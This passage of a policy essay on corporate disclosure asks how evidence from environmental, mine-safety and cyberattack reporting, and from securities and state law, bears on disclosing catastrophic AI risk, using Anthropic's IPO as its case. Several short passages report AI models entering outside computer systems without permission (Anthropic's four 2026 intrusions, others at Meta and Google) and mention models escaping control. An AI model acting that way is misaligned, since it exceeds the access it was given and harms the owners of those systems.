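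Barth, McNichols and Wilson (1997) tried to explain why some companies disclosed more than others. They scored the disclosures in the 1989 to 1993 annual reports of 257 companies, from four industries with many Superfund sites, and compared the scores with EPA data and other public records. Disclosure varied with regulators' enforcement, with uncertainty about how the parties would split the bill, and with the company's concerns about lawsuits, negotiations and raising money. Uncertainty about the site itself made no significant difference.

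Companies often say they cannot estimate a loss because the facts are unclear. Barth and colleagues' result suggests that tactics also matter, since a company negotiating its share of a bill has good reason not to publish the amount it expects to pay. GAO criticised the study for not explaining how accurately it matched companies to sites, and because companies with heavy Superfund exposure do not represent companies in general.

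### What outsiders cannot know

The GAO review, the most careful survey of this research, concluded that "little is known" about how fully companies disclose environmental information. GAO staff found 27 original studies from 1995 to 2003. They rejected 12 as badly flawed or off the subject and found serious limitations in the remaining 15. Nine of the 15 tried to judge whether companies met the SEC's requirements, and most concluded that companies did not. But all nine used criteria that went beyond the rules or depended on the researchers' own reading of them.

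When a company discloses no liability, it may have none, may have judged it immaterial or may be breaking the law, and an outsider without its records cannot tell which. For example, *Environmental Commitments and Liabilities of U.S. Corporations* (1994) covers 645 large companies, most of which disclosed nothing on environmental issues, and some of them probably had nothing to disclose.

Patten and Freedman (2008), in *The GAO investigation of corporate environmental disclosure*, called the GAO's review "an opportunity missed". One weakness is that GAO staff named company records as the missing evidence but then relied on public filings.

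Their own small test is more relevant to AI disclosure. They read the 2003 filings of 20 electricity companies that were among the largest emitters of carbon dioxide. The United States had no federal limits on greenhouse gases at the time. Nineteen discussed how such limits might affect them, and most said the effect could be material, but none gave a dollar figure.

Another study in the review covered 38 coal-burning electricity companies just after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and 22 of them estimated what compliance would cost. The two groups of companies are small and come from different years, but the contrast makes sense because a company can estimate the cost of a law after Congress has passed it. An AI developer's liability for a future pandemic is much closer to the greenhouse gas limits of 2003, and a rule that only invited developers to discuss it would probably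 produce similar paragraphs without figures.

SEC guidance has led companies to write more, but they have not always disclosed figures. In 1993, SEC staff published examples of the disclosures they expected. *Changing superfund disclosure* (2000) reports that filings by 95 companies contained more environmental information in 1994 than in 1986. *Environmental Disclosures in the Oil and Gas Industry* (2006) reports that most petroleum companies in its sample said they had recorded clean-up costs, but only about half or fewer disclosed the amount.

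### Climate reports

The best-known criticism of climate reports is *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (2022), by Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to sort passages of company reports by subject, and applied it to reports from more than 800 companies that had publicly endorsed the Task Force's recommendations. Endorsing the recommendations barely changed what the companies disclosed. They wrote mostly about governance and risk management, and much less about strategy and metrics, where an investor would find the costs.

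In a second study, Bingler and colleagues (2024) measured vagueness in 14,584 annual reports that large companies around the world published between 2010 and 2020. Their "cheap talk" index is the share of a company's climate commitments that contain nothing specific. A report with 40 passages about commitments, 30 of which have no figure, date or concrete action, scores 0.75. Scores were higher on average for companies that supported voluntary climate initiatives and lower for companies that investors had pressed directly about climate. Companies with higher scores also tended to have faster-growing emissions.

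The index measures how specific a promise is, not whether it is true, so a company could lower its score by inventing a precise target. Many companies also publish the details in separate sustainability reports, which were not part of the model's input. The link with emissions is a correlation, so vague language may only be a symptom of having no plan.

Another weakness of voluntary reporting is that companies can choose what to count. The US Department of Energy once ran a voluntary register where companies could report individual projects that cut greenhouse gases. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure* describes how companies could report reductions there while their total emissions rose. Companies that stayed out of the register cut their emissions more than those that joined.

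Companies also withhold voluntary information when publishing it becomes legally risky. *Do Managers Factor Litigation Risk into Their Environmental Disclosure Decisions?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that after a company was sued over its environmental disclosures, similar companies became more likely to publish future targets and less likely to publish past emissions. A plaintiff can check a past figure immediately but would struggle to prove a target false before its date arrives. A study of more than 60,000 earnings calls by 2,811 companies, described by the University of Maryland (2025), found that EPA scrutiny reduced the amount and quality of voluntary environmental disclosure by 18 percent on average. An AI developer under investigation would have the same incentive to stop publishing its safety results.

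Mandatory rules work better than voluntary reporting, although much depends on their design. Krueger, Sautner and colleagues (2024) compared countries before and after they required environmental and social reporting, and found that companies' shares became easier to trade, a sign that buyers and sellers had more equal information. The effect was strongest where a government imposed the rule and did not let companies skip reporting by explaining why.

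Outside checks, which accountants call assurance, also seem to make disclosures more accurate. Ballou, Chen and colleagues (2018) found that companies whose sustainability reports had been through an outside check were more likely to correct their earlier figures, probably because the checkers found mistakes that would otherwise have stayed in print. Careful companies may also be more likely to hire checkers, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the check from the company's own care. Most climate checks give only "limited" assurance, in which the checker reports that it noticed nothing wrong, and they require much less evidence than an audit of the accounts.

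### Money figures in the newest reports

There is still little evidence on IFRS S2, the international climate standard, because few companies had to apply it before 2025. The organisation behind the standard reviewed companies' 2023 reports against the Task Force's older recommendations and found that 82 percent of companies made at least one of the eleven recommended disclosures, but only 2 to 3 percent made all of them. In the Task Force's own annual reviews, the disclosure closest to tail risk, on how the business would hold up under different climate scenarios, was usually the rarest.

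The first reports under the EU's sustainability directive came out in 2025. EFRAG, which drafts the standards, reviewed 656 of them and found that about 55 percent disclosed a plan for moving to a low-carbon business. Fewer estimated what climate change will cost, partly because the rules let companies omit the expected financial effects of environmental risks in their first year. In July 2025 the European Commission extended this exemption to cover 2025 and 2026. Regulators thus postponed the figure that is hardest to produce, and they would probably face the same pressure under an AI rule.

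Companies often give ratings instead of dollar amounts. Franco-Nevada, a Canadian company that finances mines in return for a share of their revenue, expects the financial effect of climate lawsuits and enforcement to range from "low" under baseline conditions to "moderate" by 2050. These ratings may well be fair, since oil and gas have brought in only about 15 percent of its revenue. But an investor cannot convert "moderate" into dollars or compare it with another company's "moderate".

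### Rules that changed what companies did

In 2013 the United Kingdom began requiring listed British companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) compared the emissions of these companies' plants with those of similar companies elsewhere in Europe, before and after the change. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, and their gross margins did not change significantly.

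A great strength of the study is that the researchers did not have to trust the companies' reports, because plants in the EU's carbon market already had to submit independently verified figures. A possible weakness is that other British policies changed at about the same time, including a minimum carbon price for power stations from April 2013, and comparing British companies with continental ones may not fully remove the effects of those policies. Tomar (2023) found that emissions fell by a similar 7.9 percent at US facilities after the EPA began publishing them, which makes it less likely that the other policies explain the British result.

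Mine safety provides even better evidence. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. That July, Congress required mine owners that file with the SEC to include each mine's safety violations, proposed fines and deaths in their financial reports. The federal mine safety agency already published this information online, so the law only put it where investors would see it.

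Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines whose owners were subject to the law with mines whose owners were not. After the law, safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent at the mines it covered, relative to the others. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9 percent, presumably because safer work is slower. Mines report their own injuries, so managers could have hidden some, but government inspectors write the citations, and those fell too. It is harder to rule out that safety improved because regulators, unions and newspapers were watching the big listed owners more closely after the explosion.

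The oldest programme of this kind is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. US manufacturing plants above certain thresholds have had to report their releases of listed chemicals each year since 1987. By 1998 the list had more than 600 chemicals, according to EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Reporting and the 1998 Public Data Release* (2018). Hamilton (1995), a study of 436 companies, found that those named in the first figures lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day of their release in 1989. Reported releases of chemicals then fell by almost half over about ten years.

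Some of that fall appeared in the reports but not in actual releases. Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that, for some chemicals, including lead, the monitors showed smaller drops than companies had reported. Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from plants that used slightly less of a chemical, dropped below the reporting threshold and stopped reporting it. Every large manufacturer also had to start reporting in the same year, so researchers have no unaffected group to compare them with.

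Pfund (2004), in *Corporate Environmental Accountability*, adds that the inventory is full of scientific data that ordinary investors find hard to use. A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so a plant can cut the total pounds it releases and still become more harmful. Similarly, an AI developer could have fewer minor incidents while building a more dangerous model.

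### Cyberattacks

The closest existing rule to AI incident reporting is the SEC's cyber rule, on which Strauss and colleagues modelled their AI plan. SEC staff had been issuing guidance on cyber disclosure since 2011 (SEC, 2023). A company must now describe in its annual report how it manages cyber risk. It must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that a cyberattack is material. Item 1.05 of the form covers the attack's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company (Morrison Foerster, *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*).

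Research from before the rule shows why the SEC wanted it. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) concluded that companies had tended to hide their more serious cyberattacks. They found that share prices fell by about 0.7 percent in the month when a company announced an attack, and by about 3.6 percent in the month when outsiders revealed a hidden one. The larger fall could also include a penalty for concealment, and nobody can study attacks that remain secret.

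Few companies have used Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the mandatory item for material cyberattacks. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had reported attacks on Form 8-K since April 2024. Of these, 15 used Item 1.05 and 26 used Item 8.01, a voluntary category for other events. In May 2024 SEC staff asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for material attacks, because some were using it for attacks they had not judged material. Filings, especially those under Item 1.05, have since become more detailed about which systems and data the attackers reached.

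The four-day deadline runs from when the company decides that an attack is material, not from the attack itself. The company makes that judgement, though the rule forbids unreasonable delay. *Cybersecurity Incidents* gives two examples from 2026. Upbound Group reported attacks under the voluntary item and called them "not material" based on the facts it had at the time. River Financial used the mandatory item in June and then amended its report three times as it learned more. Early reports of AI incidents would probably need as many corrections, since a developer may take weeks to work out why a model did something.

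Businesses object that a public report can help the attackers. In November 2023, a month before companies had to comply with the disclosure rule, a ransomware gang reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose an attack. The two Republican commissioners at the time, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had opposed the rule, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Republicans now control the SEC, which dropped its main cyber disclosure lawsuit, against the software company SolarWinds, in November 2025.

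In April 2026 five financial trade associations urged the SEC to rescind both parts of the rule, or to narrow them and add safe harbours (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). A footnote in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) shows that they wanted the same changes for foreign companies listed in the United States. The rule was still in force when River Financial filed in June, but it may not last long enough to be a precedent for AI.

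### Features of the more useful disclosures

Four features help explain why some of these disclosures were much more informative than others: a measured quantity, a fixed format, a reporting trigger that requires no judgement, and someone who checks what is reported.

| Disclosure | Measured quantity | Fixed format | Trigger without judgement | Checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution cases | Yes | No | Yes, mostly | Rarely | Companies omitted about three-quarters |
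| Contaminated land | An estimate | No | No | Auditors | Many reports without amounts |
| Climate commitments | Rarely | No | No | Rarely | Mostly vague |
| UK emissions | Yes | Partly | Yes | Verifiers of plant data | Emissions fell about 8 percent |
| Mine safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Government inspectors | Injuries fell 13 percent |
| Toxic releases | Yes, often estimated | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Reported releases fell by almost half, partly on paper |
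| Cyberattacks | Rarely | Loosely | No | Rarely | 15 of 41 companies used the mandatory item |

The pollution cases show that no single feature is enough. The mine safety law had all four and produced the most convincing improvement. But seven examples cannot prove that the features caused the results, since legislators may find it easier to write good rules for harms that are easy to count.

The mine safety law also has a better trigger than the cyber rule. A mine owner must file a Form 8-K within four business days of receiving an order from a government inspector over an imminent danger, whether or not the order is material. An AI rule could similarly require a report whenever a model enters an outside computer system without permission. Anthropic's four break-ins and those at Meta and Google would all have met that test, however little they cost.

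A regulator could also specify the format, for example by requiring every developer to list the same kinds of incident for each model. Checking the reports would be harder, because AI developers have no equivalent of the government inspectors who visit every underground mine at least four times a year and write the citations that the owner must publish. Most of what a developer would report also happens on its own computers.

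All of this would improve disclosure of small incidents but not of the catastrophe itself. Nearly all the evidence concerns harms that are frequent or easy to measure. Both the mine safety law and the Toxics Release Inventory followed a disaster, but the disclosures they created cover routine violations and pollution. Christensen and colleagues could detect a 13 percent fall in injuries because miners are injured every week. If a disaster happened once a decade on average and disclosure made it 13 percent less frequent, researchers would need roughly 8,700 years of records from before the rule and another 8,700 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

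The US government has required companies to disclose their worst possible accidents. Under a Clean Air Act programme, about 15,000 facilities holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals had to submit plans to the EPA by June 1999. Each plan included a worst-case scenario and an estimate of how many people lived within range. The EPA set the main assumptions. For example, a plant storing a toxic gas had to assume that its largest container emptied in ten minutes in light wind. Plants did not have to estimate how likely their scenario was.

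An AI rule could copy nearly all of the design of the chemical scenarios, which used a fixed format and a definite threshold and gave a number that the EPA could recalculate. The scenarios did not include the cost to the company, which investors would also need. In August 1999, after the FBI and others warned that terrorists could use the scenarios to choose targets, Congress restricted public access to them. People could still read the scenarios for up to ten facilities a month in federal reading rooms, where they could take notes but not make copies.

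## What can compel a company to disclose

Congress passed a law requiring chemical plants to describe their worst possible accidents, but no federal law requires AI developers to do the same for their investors. A developer's disclosures beyond the SEC's existing Items therefore depend largely on who could sue it and over which document.

### Silence and half-truths

A company has no general duty to tell investors every material fact. It must disclose one if a rule requires it, or if omitting it would make the company's other statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b), an SEC antifraud rule, over the omission of a required fact unless the omission makes one of the company's statements misleading.

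Macquarie owned terminals that stored fuel oil, including a heavy kind that was close to 3 percent sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5 percent cap on sulphur in ships' fuel, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. After Macquarie announced in February 2018 that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the heavy fuel was shrinking, its shares fell 41 percent. Moab, an investor, argued that Item 303 had required Macquarie to report the cap as a known trend.

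Moab relied on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities. All nine justices agreed that the relevant part of the rule covers lies and half-truths but not pure silence, even when Item 303 requires a company to disclose the fact. Justice Sotomayor compared pure silence to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

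If the developer whose tests show that its model could help an amateur make a pathogen never mentions biological misuse in its annual report, it may have broken Item 303, but investors cannot sue under this part of Rule 10b-5. If the report says that the company tests every model for biological misuse but omits the result, investors have a good claim. A developer that writes a lot about safety therefore takes more legal risk than one that writes nothing. The SEC can still enforce Item 303 against a silent company, and the Court left open whether other parts of Rule 10b-5, which cover fraudulent schemes, might apply to pure silence.

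### Why a prospectus carries more risk than an annual report

The Court contrasted Rule 10b-5 with Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. Under Section 11, investors can sue if the filing omits a material fact that the rules require, even if nothing it says is misleading. They do not have to prove the company meant to deceive them or, usually, that they read the document. The directors, the officers who signed it and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. All of them have a strong reason to add warnings, which helps explain why Anthropic's ran to 93 pages.

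Anthropic's shares sold at $83 in its offering and closed the first day at $97.17, DMNews reports. If a serious omission came to light and the shares fell to $50, a buyer at either price could claim at most $33 a share, because Section 11 limits damages to the offer price minus the later value. Claims on all 980 million shares would total about $32 billion, although the company could reduce that by proving that part of the fall had other causes.

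Section 11 claims become harder to bring over time. Investors must trace their shares to the registered offering, which is easy while no other shares trade and very hard once employees and early backers start selling theirs. Claims also expire no later than three years after the offering. Liability depends on what was true when the registration took effect, which for Anthropic was November 18. The training delay that Amodei announced on November 30 could support a claim only if the company had already decided on it, or knew it was likely, by November 18.

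Later reports fall mainly under Rule 10b-5. Investors must show that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless, and the facts they allege must suggest intent at least as strongly as any innocent explanation. Total damages can be larger than under Section 11, because the offer price does not cap them and anyone who bought while the deception lasted can join the suit.

| | Prospectus for a first share sale (Section 11) | Annual and quarterly reports (Rule 10b-5) |
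|---|---|---|
| Company is silent about a fact the rules require | Investors can sue | In general, only the SEC can act |
| Company tells a half-truth | Investors can sue | Investors can sue |
| Proof of intent by the company | Not needed | Intent or recklessness |
| Protection for honest forecasts | Only what judges have developed | The 1995 statute as well |

Anthropic's first annual report will therefore carry less legal risk than its prospectus did, and the company's lawyers could drop some of the grimmer passages with little fear of a private lawsuit. They would have to reconsider if the company registered another share sale, because the annual report would normally become part of the new prospectus and be subject to Section 11.

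### Publishing a probability

A developer that published a probability of catastrophe would be stating an opinion. In its 2015 Omnicare decision, the Supreme Court explained when an opinion can violate Section 11. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued the company over alleged kickbacks from drug makers, and investors claimed the statement had been false.

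The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still break the law by stating an opinion it does not hold, or by leaving out facts about how it formed the opinion that contradict what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having asked a lawyer.

Suppose a company writes in its prospectus, "We believe the yearly chance that our models cause a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000." A catastrophe the following year would not make this false, since 1-in-1,000 events do happen. But if the chief executive had just told the board that the chance was 1 in 50, the company would not have held the opinion it published. If nobody at the company had done any analysis, or if its only study had produced an estimate of 1 in 50, the statement would probably mislead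 investors by leaving that out. If three of its forty safety researchers thought the figure too low, the company would face little legal risk, because investors expect companies to weigh conflicting evidence when forming an opinion.

Amodei's public estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe would complicate any official figure from Anthropic. Because the estimate has no end date, it does not strictly contradict a small yearly chance, but a plaintiff would compare the two numbers.

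The Omnicare ruling protects an honest estimate even in a first share sale, where the 1995 safe harbour does not apply, so lawyers need not fear a wrong number as much as they usually do. The main danger is the company's internal documents, which plaintiffs can demand once a case gets past its early stages. A developer that has never written down an estimate has none to hand over. This discourages developers from making estimates and puts those that have studied the question, whose disclosures would be the most useful, at greater risk.

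### Vale's dam

The SEC's case against Vale, a Brazilian mining company, is probably the closest precedent for legal action over a false safety claim made before a catastrophe. On January 25, 2019, a dam holding back mining waste near Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people. Vale lost more than $4 billion in market value. US securities law applied because Vale's shares also trade in New York (Crowell & Moring, *SEC Charges Vale with Securities Law Violations after Brumadinho Dam Collapse*, 2022).

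The SEC (2022) alleged that Vale had manipulated dam safety audits since 2016. According to a summary of the complaint in a database kept by NYU Law, Vale allegedly obtained stability declarations with laboratory data it knew to be unreliable, hid important information from its safety auditors, ignored minimum safety standards and removed auditors who threatened its ability to get the declarations. Meanwhile, it told investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" and that 100 percent of its dams had certificates of stability. In filings between October 2016 and December 2018, it also said that it had found no anomalies in the dams, according to Compliance Week's *SEC accuses Vale of safety audit manipulation in 2019 dam collapse*.

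As Cooley PubCo points out, many of the statements came from Vale's sustainability reports, not its SEC filings. A company can therefore commit securities fraud in a document that no securities rule required it to write. For an AI developer, such documents could include a safety policy on its website or the report it publishes with a new model.

Vale settled with the SEC in March 2023 for $55.9 million, made up of a $25 million penalty and repaid gains with interest. It did not admit the allegations. Two years earlier, it had agreed to pay about $7 billion in Brazil for the damage, so the SEC settlement added less than 1 percent to the bill. On those figures, the prospect of an SEC case would have given Vale little additional financial reason to fix the dam.

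The SEC could bring the case because Vale had made statements that records could disprove. Its lawyers did not need to show that Vale should have predicted the collapse or to estimate how likely it had been. A dam's safety factor is its strength divided by the force pushing on it. An expert panel had recommended a factor of at least 1.3 for this kind of failure, and the firm that certified the dam in 2018 had calculated 1.09. Investigators could compare those numbers with the certificate and ask Vale's former auditors what had happened.

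| What Vale said | A similar claim by an AI developer | Records that could disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| All our dams have stability certificates | An outside laboratory tested every model before release | The laboratory's reports and their dates |
| We found no anomalies | No model of ours has entered an outside system without permission | Access logs and complaints from the systems' owners |
| We follow the strictest international practices | We follow our published safety framework | Test results and the minutes of release decisions |

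AI has no equivalent of the 1.3 safety factor used for dams. Dam engineers broadly agree about what makes a dam dangerous, but a developer that calls its model safe is expressing an opinion that no single measurement could refute. Cases against AI developers are therefore more likely to concern procedures, such as a company claiming to have run a test that it hadn't. Dropping an outside evaluator whose findings might delay a release would look a lot like Vale's treatment of its auditors.

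The case is also discouraging because the SEC did not charge Vale until three years after the collapse, even though the company's claims could have been checked for more than two years before it.

So far the SEC has shown little interest in what large AI companies say about safety. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) counted 23 AI-related cases the SEC had brought in federal court since 2000. Only three were against public companies, all of them small, and most of the 23 involved promotional schemes or share offerings that never took place.

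### The SEC's present policy

After Macquarie, Item 303 has much less force in annual reports unless the SEC enforces it. Thomson Reuters reported in February that Atkins wants to move towards "the minimum effective dose of regulation". In 2026, the SEC has been proposing to cut what companies must report.

| 2026 | SEC proposal |
|---|---|
| May 5 | Let companies report every six months instead of every quarter |
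| May 19 | Let more companies use lighter reporting requirements |
| May 29 | Rescind the climate rule |
| September 16 | End the federal rule that puts shareholders' proposals to a vote |
| November 13 | Cut what companies disclose about executives' pay |

On September 1, Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026) described the SEC's reporting changes as widely expected to become final soon, despite considerable opposition to half-yearly reports. Of these changes, half-yearly reporting would affect disclosure of AI risk most directly. A developer whose safeguards failed badly in January must now update its risk factors in the quarterly report due in about May. If it chose the half-yearly form described in Orrick's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Semiannual Reporting by Reporting Companies* (2026), it could probably wait until August. Atkins (2026) noted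 that companies could still hold earnings calls as often as they like, but executives seldom use those calls to update what they have said about risks.

The September proposal would make it harder for investors to ask for more disclosure. Shareholders can currently use Rule 14a-8 to put a request, such as one for a report on AI safety, into the company's own voting papers. Without the rule, state law would determine whether companies must publish such requests, and no state requires them to, according to Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

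The SEC has also made it easier for companies to keep investors out of court. In September 2025 it announced that it would stop delaying share offerings over company rules that force investors to take securities claims to private arbitration individually. Someone who lost $33 on each of 100 shares has a claim of $3,300, which would not pay for a lawyer, but in a class action that person would share the cost with everyone else who lost money. Many lawyers read a 2025 change to Delaware's company law as barring such rules, which would protect Anthropic's shareholders, but companies can incorporate in another state.

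When SEC staff review a draft prospectus, they can ask the company to add facts or figures. The SEC publishes this correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends, so the letters about Anthropic's prospectus could appear from mid-December 2026. They would show whether the staff asked for any estimate of catastrophic losses.

### Senator Warren's letter

Politicians have asked for more than the SEC has. On October 27, 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei about the risks in Anthropic's prospectus. She argued that the risks "demand greater scrutiny before they become intertwined with the public capital ..." (quoted in DMNews). Common Dreams summarized her complaint in the headline *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'* (2026).

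According to the Chinese technology site DoNews, Warren asked whether Anthropic's safety controls matched its models' abilities and how raising money from the public would affect the risks. Warren also asked about spending commitments that the company cannot cancel, and how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it. The deadline for answers was November 3. On November 18, the day before trading began, Warren publicly complained that Anthropic had failed to answer for the threat to Americans' retirement savings, and called on the SEC to protect investors.

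On the same day as the letter to Amodei, three senior House Democrats wrote to five AI companies, including Anthropic. They asked for every known incident in which a model had escaped control or someone had bypassed its safeguards, and for notice of new ones within 48 hours, or 24 if critical infrastructure was involved. Their request would cover far more than the SEC's rules, because an incident would count however little it cost.

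Officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico made a request closer to climate-style scenario analysis. They asked Anthropic to publish a report on how delaying a model would affect its revenue, cash flow, debt payments and profits, according to the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社, 2026). Anthropic could estimate these effects without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Such a report might have helped investors when Anthropic announced a delay twelve days after its prospectus took effect.

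Letters like these have no legal force. In June, Warren asked the SEC to delay SpaceX's share sale, citing the company's valuation and governance (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026)). SpaceX issued its final prospectus two days later. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Cailian Press expects Warren to chair the committee from January. A chair can call hearings and, with enough support on the committee, subpoena documents. Congress can ask for a document without showing that it is material to investors.

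### Developers that the rules do not reach

OpenAI cannot lawfully deceive the private investors who buy its shares, because Rule 10b-5 covers private sales too. But Items 105 and 303 do not apply to it yet, so it can stay silent about almost anything, as long as what it does say is not misleading.

Rule 10b-5 also covers only securities that trade on a US exchange or that people buy in the United States, as the Supreme Court ruled in 2010. The rule applied to Vale because Vale was listed in New York. It mostly doesn't apply to MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, or to a Chinese developer that raises its money privately at home. If a US disclosure rule became expensive enough to comply with, some developers might stay private longer to avoid it.

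### Authority and free speech

To write an AI disclosure rule, the SEC would first have to show that it has the legal authority. The 1933 Act gives it seemingly broad power to require information that is in the public interest or protects investors. But in 2022 the Supreme Court decided that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Opponents could also quote the SEC's own argument for rescinding its climate rule. According to Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit*, investor advocates doubt that the rescission is lawful, so a court may yet decide the question.

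A rule about a developer's own losses would be easier to defend than one about harm to the public. In the Larkmoor example, the SEC could plausibly defend requiring the line for the company's total cost, but would struggle to defend the line for harm that others are left to bear. Congress could resolve the question by passing a law, as it did for mine safety in 2010.

The SEC could also publish guidance instead of a rule. Jia, in *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*, recommends that it start by explaining how the existing Items apply to AI. The SEC did this for cyberattacks, issuing staff guidance in 2011 and a rule in 2023, though twelve years would be a long wait for an AI rule. Jia wondered whether the AI guidance would arrive before the first prospectus from a leading developer, and it did not.

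The First Amendment limits what federal and state governments can make a company say. Since 1985 courts have allowed laws that require businesses to state purely factual and uncontroversial information, and have examined other compelled statements more strictly. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of an SEC rule that made companies state that their products had not been found free of minerals that fund armed groups around the Congo. The judges thought this forced companies to confess to a moral fault.

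California's SB 261 tests the same limit. The 2023 law requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $500 million in revenue to report their climate risk every two years. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, arguing that the law forces companies to speculate in public about a controversial subject. California replied that the reports are ordinary commercial disclosure that helps investors. In August 2025 a district judge refused to block the law. The Ninth Circuit suspended it that November, weeks before the first reports were due, and in November 2026 blocked it again while letting the state require companies to report their own emissions.

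That outcome roughly follows the line between facts and judgements, since a company can measure its own emissions but can only give an opinion about how climate change will affect its business. By the same reasoning, a law that made developers count the times their models entered outside systems would probably survive a legal challenge. A law that made them publish a probability of human extinction would be at serious risk of being struck down, because experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. A requirement to report on a scenario with assumptions set by the government falls between the two, and would be easier to defend if the company could say that the assumptions were not its own.

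Courts may give disclosure rules for securities filings more leeway than they gave SB 261. For decades, Item 303 has required companies to state their views about the future, and courts have generally treated that requirement as a normal part of selling shares to the public.

### State laws that do not depend on selling shares

Three states instead regulate companies because of the models they build. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore applies to OpenAI as well as Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta.

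A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must publish any important change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Specified causes include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. The definition applies whether or not the developer would lose money.

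Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But most kinds of incident count only if someone is killed or injured. Anthropic's four intrusions of 2026 apparently injured nobody and involved no deception of the company, so it probably didn't have to report them. The House Democrats' request would have covered them.

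The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Unlike a securities case, a case under this law doesn't require anyone to have bought shares or lost money on them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the financial news site The Paypers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July.

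All three laws could face the free-speech challenge that stopped SB 261, although a framework is easier to defend as fact because it describes what the company does. The Trump administration is also a threat, since a December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

A published framework may be most useful to investors as a set of promises that somebody can check. A developer cannot easily tell shareholders that its safeguards are thorough if its framework omits a test, and an audit could reveal that the developer ignored the framework. The incident reports will help investors less, because California keeps them confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries. An investor would usually learn of a particular incident from a whistleblower, whom SB 53 protects, or from documents in a lawsuit.

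Suppose Larkmoor promises in its framework to test each model for six weeks before release, and states in its annual report that it follows the framework. In 2028 an Illinois audit finds that the company tested two models for only three weeks. California could fine Larkmoor up to $1 million for each false statement about its compliance. If the news cut Larkmoor's $300 billion value by 5 percent, shareholders would lose $15 billion. They could sue to recover the loss under Rule 10b-5 if they could show that executives knew about the shortened tests.

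## Whether investors act on disclosed catastrophe risk

State fines for false safety statements are tiny compared with what shareholders could lose, so disclosure would discipline a developer mainly through its investors. For that to work, investors would have to read a warning of catastrophe and then pay less for the shares, vote differently or sue. Anthropic's listing shows what investors did after one unusually grim warning, but it is hard to tell why.

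### The shares after the warning

About three weeks after Anthropic published its prospectus, investors bought $81 billion of its shares. They paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 the company first proposed, according to KSL's *Anthropic surges after biggest IPO on record*. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, DMNews reports, and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the IPO price. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that US stock indexes hit seven-month lows the same day.

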